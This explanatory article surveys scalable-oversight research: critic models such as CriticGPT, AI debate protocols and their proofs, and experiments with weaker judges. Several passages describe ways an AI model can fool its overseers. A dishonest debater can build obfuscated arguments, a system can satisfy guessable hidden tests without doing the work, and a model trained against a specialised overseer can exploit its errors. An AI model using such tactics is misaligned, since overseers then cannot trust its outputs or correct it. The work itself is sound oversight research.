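Hidden tests can be guessable in the same way. Suppose the clerk checks the invoice program on one secret amount. If she picks £100 half the time, perhaps because it is a round number, a program that handles only £100 passes half the time. Her advantage depends on how well the system could guess the amount from all the information it has, including what it learned in training.

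It often helps when the system correctly infers something the overseer knows. If it works out from a supplier's later invoice that the firm must have paid £4,510, and corrects the books, the clerk no longer knows more than the system about that payment, but she doesn't need to. Inference is a problem when the system can work out what she will check and satisfy the check without doing the work.

Some information is impossible to infer, however capable the system is. Kumar and colleagues point out that a judge cannot recover a distinction that its input does not contain, and this limit applies equally to the system being judged. Suppose the bank might have paid out either £4,150 or £4,510, and everything the system has, including its training, would be the same in both cases. Its entry then cannot depend on which amount the bank paid, so it can't be reliably right in both cases. A better system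 might extract more from the invoices, but it still couldn't tell the two cases apart, just as Alice can't tell two identical balls apart.

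## When does a critique give a weaker judge the knowledge it lacks?

A critique, a written objection to an answer, can help a judge who has all the evidence it needs but hasn't noticed the part that matters. For example, McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT, a critic model, a function ChatGPT had written to open files only if they are inside the folder /safedir. The function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT objected that a user could get past the check with a similarly named folder. A reviewer who would have approved the function can confirm this by trying one path, such as /safedir_old/passwords.txt, instead of having to decide whether the whole function is safe.

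A critique of this kind helps only when the answer is wrong, since there is no valid objection to a correct one. The judge therefore has to recognise invented objections. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic finds the flaw in 60% of the wrong answers and invents one in 20% of the correct answers. Suppose also that the judge rejects an answer only after confirming an objection, and confirms 90% of the real objections and 10% of the invented ones. The judge then rejects 108 wrong answers and 16 correct ones. A judge who repeats the critic's verdict rejects 120 wrong answers but also 160 correct ones. By checking, the judge catches slightly fewer errors but makes a tenth as many false rejections.

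### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. The human writers of some summaries had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. Other people then listed every problem they could find. Those who saw eight critiques from a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. Their objections were almost as likely to be valid, since the writers accepted 71% of them, compared with 73% without help. But most of the extra problems they found were minor.

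Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model: writing a good answer, recognising a bad one and explaining what is wrong with it. In one test task, the model had to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a set held. One condition required g to be false, f to be true or a to be true, but the model had made g true and both f and a false. A critique that names this condition lets a judge confirm the error by looking up three values. If the judge learns only that something is wrong, it has to trust the model or go through every condition.

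Saunders and colleagues found that models recognised flaws in their own answers that they did not explain in their critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear sign that the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them was closing. A model that recognises wrong answers well may therefore still be a poor critic, because the judge can check only what the critic writes.

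### CriticGPT and invented bugs

CriticGPT (2024) applied the idea to programs. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The researchers scored critiques against these descriptions. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers, who wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

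The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it raised a problem, a second person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person lowered it that much 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticized, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general.

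CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Critiques with more comments caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{quality score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which miss less but raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would lead to the best-trained model.

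Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than reviews people wrote unaided. This was a useful division of work, in which the model found possible flaws and the contractors rejected some of the bad objections.

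### Can a weaker model use the objection?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a weaker model can do the contractors' job. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison setup, open consultancy, was the same but had no critic. The judge could read the whole problem in both setups. The answers were programs for 976 competitive programming problems, scored with hidden tests, and solutions to 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from examples how one grid turns into another.

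The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which a judge cannot raise by giving the same verdict every time. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "wrong", let $h$ be the number of times the judge gives it rightly, $f$ the number of times the judge gives it wrongly, and $m$ the number of times the judge should have given it and did not. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h+f+m},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Take again 1,000 answers of which 200 are wrong. A judge who accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones scores 0.88 for "correct" and 0.44 for "wrong", so macro-F1 is 0.66. Somebody who accepts everything unread is also right 800 times, but scores 0.89 and 0, an average of 0.44. If the first judge accepted only 30% of the wrong answers, macro-F1 would rise by 13 points, to 0.79.

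The table shows the change in macro-F1, in points, from consultancy to debate, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, for instance by tracing the program on an example.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
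| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. For the other two, the data rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points but not smaller ones. In the first pairing, debate cut the share of wrong programs the judge accepted from about 61% to about 33%, and the judge rejected correct programs about as often as before. Simpler instructions improved that judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for this pairing.

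They conclude that a critic helps when it gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to tell correct answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone. It also requires the judge to check the critic's objection as a claim rather than summarise it as testimony.

In one example from the first pairing, the judge used an objection well. The program had to build a tree with $n$ points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the program turned down a request only if $s$ was below $n$. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried $n=3$, $s=3$, a test that neither debater had run. The smallest total for three points is 5, with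 3 for the whole tree and 1 for each of two branches, so no tree has a total of 3. The judge rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge failed on a much easier check. The critic objected that a program gave the wrong output for $n=0$, where the right answer is 1. The critic was right that the program failed, though it printed 4, not 0 as the critic claimed. The judge drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for $n=0$ and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

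All five debaters were better at checking answers than at solving problems, so this gap did not predict where debate would help. But on the code problems, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better than its judge. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the critic, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 under debate, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

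A critic can also help a judge by agreeing. Claude Opus 4.5 was too strict a judge when it saw only the answer. After it also saw the critic's first statement, it accepted correct solutions 33 percentage points more often and wrong ones 9 points more often.

That first statement gave the judges almost all of the benefit. Where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later exchanges in 94% to 99% of cases. In the first pairing, stopping after one critique roughly halved the text the models had to process. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain in either pairing where the researchers tried it.

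The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both requirements failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In principle, a critic no better than the judge could still help by finding different flaws, as long as the judge checked its objections, but none of the pairings tests this. A judge that copies its critic is only as trustworthy as that critic, so it matters whether the judges that gained from debate checked the objections. They scored within 3 points of their critics, as they would have if they had copied them. The evidence that they checked comes from the transcripts, which another model, Claude Opus, classified, and no human checked its labels.

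Telling a judge to check everything can also backfire. Under the original instructions, one judge invented a bug in a correct program that both debaters had approved, even though the line just before the supposed bug prevented it. Critics made similar mistakes. They objected to a correct solution in at most 2% of the puzzles but in 3% to 11% of the programs. While tracing one program, a critic skipped a step that lowered a counter and got the wrong output, then repeated the same trace after the proposer had pointed out the missing step. A judge that cannot run the program can find a false trace convincing.

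### A reviewer that can run the code

Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's code reviewer as the same underlying model as Codex, the system that writes the code, with a different task. The reviewer may still notice mistakes that it would make itself, because it can run programs, and a single well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong.

The reviewer also works with more evidence than earlier critics had. Many older tools gave the model only the changed lines, which may look fine but break something elsewhere in the project. With only those lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could see the whole project and run code, it found more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and separate training for code review improved it further. Running the code is especially useful when the writer and reviewer are the same model. If both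 wrongly assume that a library function sorts its results, a test run can reveal a mistake that rereading may not.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

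Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, a developer needs 10 minutes to check a reviewer's comment, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. A comment that would save 2 minutes by catching a spelling mistake is not worth making even if it is certainly right. During training, when a program acts on the reviewer's objections, false alarms do less harm and missed bugs matter more. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using one reviewer for both purposes.

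By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Developers altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard these two rates as similar and take them as a sign that the shared model has not seriously weakened the review. But developers can respond only to the comments the reviewer makes. If Codex and its reviewer tended to miss the same bugs, those bugs would produce no comments and would not affect either rate.

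Another test measured how many known bugs the reviewer found with less computing power. It still found a large share of them using a small fraction of the computing power that the code's writer had used. But as the researchers reduced the budget, its performance fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. The known bugs came from an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so this test could not reveal a shared blind spot either.

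Checking an objection can be hard even for an expert. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalled dismissing some of the reviewer's comments, then finding after an hour's work that they were right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to assess the comments also found it hard to judge them for code they did not maintain. Developers had also begun to rely on the reviewer, and some might treat a review without comments as proof that the code was safe.

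### Training models only to oversee

If an overseer needs only a local advantage, developers could train a model for one oversight task instead of waiting for one that is stronger in general. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) argues that specialised overseers trained on large amounts of safety-relevant data can keep pace with more capable systems. At Transluce, a research organisation, Schwettmann and colleagues train models to find situations where another model behaves badly. Someone describes the behaviour in a detailed rubric, and the investigating model is rewarded when it finds a message that produces it. One such model posed as a depressed user and got a Qwen model to recommend self-injury. Finding such a message may take a very long search, but anyone can see that the reply is dangerous.

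CriticGPT's results support specialisation. McAleese and colleagues estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many hidden bugs. The special training focused narrowly on code, but it also helped CriticGPT find errors in other kinds of answers.

The approach depends on a supply of flaws that somebody can recognise, though. People can plant a bug and record where it is, but planted bugs differ from the ones models make by accident. People and programs can't reward a model for finding a flaw if they can't recognise it when they see it. Rare behaviour is also difficult to find because the investigator almost never earns a reward, though Schwettmann describes a method that gives it a smoother signal. Even a successful search shows only that a situation can produce the behaviour,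 not how often users will encounter that situation. Training a system against a specialised overseer may also teach it to exploit the overseer's errors.

### People who already know the system's answer

Critiques are of little use to people who are already convinced that an answer is right and look for evidence to support it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four (75%) correctly when asked directly. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, up from 55% but still less often than the model.

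Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to be reliable. But on questions the model had got wrong, those who had read both arguments did clearly better. An argument for the other answer gives the reader an objection to the model's answer, so this result fits the idea that a critique helps most when the answer is wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

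In a second experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who researched without AI help were also right 73% of the time.

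Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, including participants who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the answer more whenever they found support for any of its claims. The list may also have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. It contained no claim that anything in the answer was wrong, so we can learn little from its failure about how well a good critique would work.

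Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests some people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose someone knows 20% of the answers, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. This strategy gets them 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%, without judging an argument. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gets 96%, only one point more than the model alone.

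Hiding the system's answer from the judge might reduce the bias, but a judge can often guess what a capable system would answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human values. That person may be inclined to believe the model before reading any argument, because it has been right about so much else.

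## How does debate reduce a hard question to one small check?

A critic's objection can itself be hard to judge. If the critic claims that a program fails on some input, and the program's author replies that the critic has misread a library function, a judge who doesn't know the library can't tell who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that the two sides keep answering each other until they disagree about something the judge can settle.

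In debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One wins when the other loses, and both learn by playing against each other, as AlphaZero did in Go. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer.

Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the food. With ten possible statements at each turn, six turns would allow a million different debates, and the judge hears only one. That debate is informative if both sides have picked their best arguments, just as a novice can get a good idea of which of two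 Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

### Halving the disagreement

Irving and colleagues also show how this works for counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), so Bob disputes her answer. Alice must now say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. She says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure, and she has to split that range too. After four splits, she is claiming that 9 is prime. The judge notes that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

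At each split, Alice has to lie about one of the halves, though she can choose which. The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. A range of 1,048,576 numbers would take 20 splits to reach a single number, and doubling the range adds one more.

Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, however long the computation takes. It can take very long, because even 100 bits of memory have about 10³⁰ possible states, and a program might go through all of them. But the debaters can repeatedly halve the part of the computation in dispute, just as they halved the range of numbers. Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and after about 100 rounds they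 disagree about a single step.

By the theorem, any problem in PSPACE has a fast judge and a debate of reasonable length in which the correct answer wins if both sides play perfectly. A fast judge working alone could answer only questions it can work out quickly, and with one untrusted helper it could also accept answers that come with a short proof.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because no real model can play perfectly on such problems and no human judge is a flawless program. Their proposal rests on the empirical claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

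A small experiment tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. Two players could see the whole picture, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. An honest player and a liar then took turns choosing the pixels. When the liar had to name a digit at the start, the honest player beat all nine possible lies for 88.9% of pictures. When the liar could instead win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, the honest player won for only 74.4%. Similarly, Alice's early figures in the prime-counting game have to stay fixed, or she could change them once she saw which half Bob disputed.

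### Checking one step in a million

The judge needs even less if Alice writes out the whole computation at the start and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this cross-examination and count how many bits the judge has to read. They describe a computation as a circuit of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

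Suppose a circuit has the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first gate is an AND of the first two inputs, the second is an OR of the last two, and the third is an AND of those two results. All three gates should output 1, but Alice wants the judge to believe that the final output is 0. If she writes 1, 1, 0 for the gates, Bob names the third gate. If she writes 1, 0, 0, the third gate follows from its inputs, but Bob names the second, because 0 OR 1 is 1. She can move the mistake but can't remove it, because the final output would be right if every gate followed from its inputs. If Bob names a correct gate, the judge will see that it is correct and Alice wins.

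In a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge needs $\log_2 s$ bits to read the number of the gate Bob has named. The judge then reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, for a total of

$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

A computation with 1,048,576 gates, or 2²⁰, therefore takes 23 bits, and one twice as large takes 24. Twenty of the 23 bits only identify which gate to check. If the judge picked a gate at random, the chance of finding a single faulty one would be less than one in a million. The method saves work only for the judge, because Alice still has to write more than a million bits and Bob has to find the mistake among them.

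Brown-Cohen and colleagues then prove that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the whole exchange and calculates a verdict. The proof applies cross-examination to that calculation too, so Alice can write it out and Bob can name a mistake in it. If the calculation takes $n^3$ gates for a question of $n$ bits, the judge reads $3\log_2 n + 3$ bits. That is 33 bits for a question of 1,024 bits and 63 for one of 1,048,576.

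The number of bits the judge must read also has a lower limit. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on those already read, could reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different bits across all possible sequences of choices. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 for the longer question. The paper's conclusion gives "around 20" as the number needed for million-bit questions, but this is the minimum. The number that the proof guarantees depends on how much calculation the judge's verdict takes.

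### What the small check takes for granted

Cross-examination works only if Bob can find the mistake. The theorem ensures he can by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With real models, Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or the text she is working from. A much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

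The judge also has to be right about the final step. A dishonest Alice can build her argument around a rare kind of step that people misjudge, which a random spot check would seldom include. UK AISI lists systematic human error among the open problems for debate. Irving's example is AI safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work. The final step may also contain unfamiliar words. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has never heard of a "free functor" but has to decide whether a statement about one follows from three others. The judge may be able to do this from the logical form alone, but the researchers ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

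Finally, the question has to break into steps that a judge can settle. Counting primes does, because the total is the sum of the counts for each part. Irving and colleagues are less sure about judgments that weigh several kinds of evidence, or that use concepts nobody can explain to the judge. The debaters must also be able to show the judge the decisive fact, so a debate can't establish how a coin landed if nobody can reveal the coin.

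### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in human debates about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has a great many steps and neither debater knows which few are wrong.

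Their simplest example uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors, which run up to the number's square root, into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of the ranges, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. If he guesses at every split, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the range with the factor 20 times in a row. If he chooses the wrong range even once, the debate ends with a true statement by Alice, and she wins.

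The judge could instead believe Bob when he says there must be an error somewhere, but then a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. A judge who checks 100 of them at random will find no error if the argument is honest, but will also find none 90% of the time if one step is false. The judge will therefore reject many true conclusions by usually believing Bob, or accept many false ones by usually believing Alice.

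Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring argument would cause trouble in practice, because Bob could explain why a flaw in it would be so hard to find. They see no similar way to expose the physics arguments, and they describe how a dishonest debater could construct them. She picks a claim that is useful for her case, probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely if it is wrong. She argues for it as an honest debater would, then repeats the procedure. If her answer is wrong, about five of every ten such claims will be false, but neither debater will know which five.

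An honest expert may not be able to offer anything that looks better. A physicist might know the answer from experience with similar problems, but a layperson needs a long chain of simple steps. Barnes and Christiano found that in such chains the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. The physicist's experience may also not help much in finding the bad step in someone else's chain.

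They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that it holds unless many steps are wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It therefore requires a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

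### Writing out the whole argument

One approach is to make one debater, Alice, write out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies this to a long contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Random checks would probably miss one bad clause, so the other debater, Bob, reads every clause and names the bad one, and a person judges only that clause.

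"Doubly-efficient" means efficient for both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than doing the task properly would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

The protocol also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws in their methods. Alice excludes one study and says that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

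But the fixed number of judgments can be very large. It grows with the square of $K$, which measures how much small shifts in people's judgments can change the final answer. With the constants printed in the paper, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgments even when $K$ is close to 1. Proofs like this often use far larger constants than necessary, so this figure is not a practical estimate.

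The bigger drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. For a large change to a program, she would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The 2018 proposal would have let her explain only the parts that Bob disputed. This method also can't verify anything she knows from experience but can't turn into steps a person could judge.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

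Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced in 2025, again lets the debaters skip most of the argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that claim, and a judge settles the last one. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses points if she didn't.

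In the factoring example, suppose Alice divides the candidates into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one of these 100 claims is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a range and says that 99% is too low. If she has no idea where the factor is, she gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points 1% of the time, for an average of

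$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

Under the older rules, she would usually have won because Bob couldn't find the flaw. Now she has to find a flaw in his probabilities.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary. Bob again says that exactly one is false and that it could be any of them. His claim implies that her conclusion is certainly false, yet his estimate for each step is only one percentage point off, so she can earn at most 0.01 points by challenging a step.

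The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win, but only when her argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if a chance of error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each smaller claim leads to a chance of error of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ in the conclusion. The 100-step argument has a $\rho$ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

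An argument from many pieces of evidence can do much better. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most of the 90 do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 0.6, so the chance of 15 or more is at most 0.6/15, or 4%. The conclusion is never more than four times as likely to be wrong as the individual studies, so $\rho$ is 4.

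*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the proof. An earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that three of the current authors found and corrected. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, so she can't exploit instability to win with a false answer. But the judge may wrongly reject a true answer if the only honest argument for it is unstable.

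That guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it depends on Bob having more computing power than Alice. If she splits each claim into $q$ parts, the factor by which his computing power exceeds hers includes $2^{3q}$. This is 512 for three parts but over a billion for ten, so she would have to introduce the 100 ranges a few at a time. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not how to train a model to find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a small model in both roles, and it didn't reach the honest outcome that the theory predicts.

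Barnes objected in the comments on the 2025 post that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscation. Solving those would require accepting long, fragile arguments when they are honest and rejecting them when they are not, and the protocol doesn't accept them even when they are honest. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, but they leave open how often there is enough in practice.

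### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If her conclusion depends too much on individual claims, Bob can show this, and she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that claim.

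Suppose Alice again says that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug. If in fact no majority does, at least 15 of her 60 claims about individual studies are false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one at random. But if she says that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single false claim would change the conclusion, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. If the rules allow a $\rho$ of at most 10, Alice loses for making such a fragile argument. For arguments that aren't majority votes, Bob calculates how often to pick each claim.

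Each study may also need splitting up. After $d$ rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least $1/\rho^d$, which is 1 in 64 for three rounds with a $\rho$ of 4. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. Running 191 debates would catch a false answer at least 95% of the time, with at most one human check in each. If every claim had 90 parts, checking everything would take 90³, or 729,000, human checks. But if all 90 parts had to be true at every level, $\rho$ would be 90 and the debates wouldn't reduce the number of human checks.

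This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee applies to each individual question instead of to an average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training more stable.

They also prove that, if human judgment is a black box that can only answer one question at a time, no protocol for such arguments can do substantially better. Finding a false claim takes at least on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgments, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. This is why they call the protocol instance-optimal.

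Bob's task is much easier than in the 2018 proposal, because he has to understand how the conclusion depends on its parts but doesn't have to know which part is false. The drawback is that the judge gets little more than a well-designed random check. In fact, the robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use for spot checks without an opponent is a special case of the limit on $\rho$.

Doing better would probably require using what Bob knows about the subject. Barnes suggests looking for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. A mathematician can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so a failure to find a flaw in a long proof is evidence that it has none. A failure to find a factor of a huge number is much weaker evidence that none exists. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving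 mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. That would leave long arguments in ordinary language that fail if any one step is wrong. For those, the judge still needs a debater who can find the wrong step.

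## Do weaker judges reach better verdicts after a debate?

The proofs about debate assume debaters who find every flaw and a judge who gets the last small step right. Experiments use a looser setup in which the judge reads a whole exchange of a few rounds and picks one of two answers. In most of these experiments, the debaters are people or models that follow written instructions, and nobody trains them on the judge's verdicts.

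Whether a debate helps depends mostly on what the judge can read. Judges who have not seen the text in dispute usually do much better after a debate, while those who have everything the debaters have usually gain little or nothing.

### Questions about a story the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to read a story, argue for a right or a wrong answer, and pick up to three short passages in support. Judges had only 90 seconds with the story. They answered more accurately when they also saw the chosen passages, but adding the arguments gave no further improvement.

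Those arguments did not answer each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the passages, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences could easily be chance.

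Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge no direct access to the story. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. The debaters could quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with models as debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 possible arguments, and the researchers kept the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive.

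The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options. In consultancy, the single consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Debaters or consultant | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
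| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

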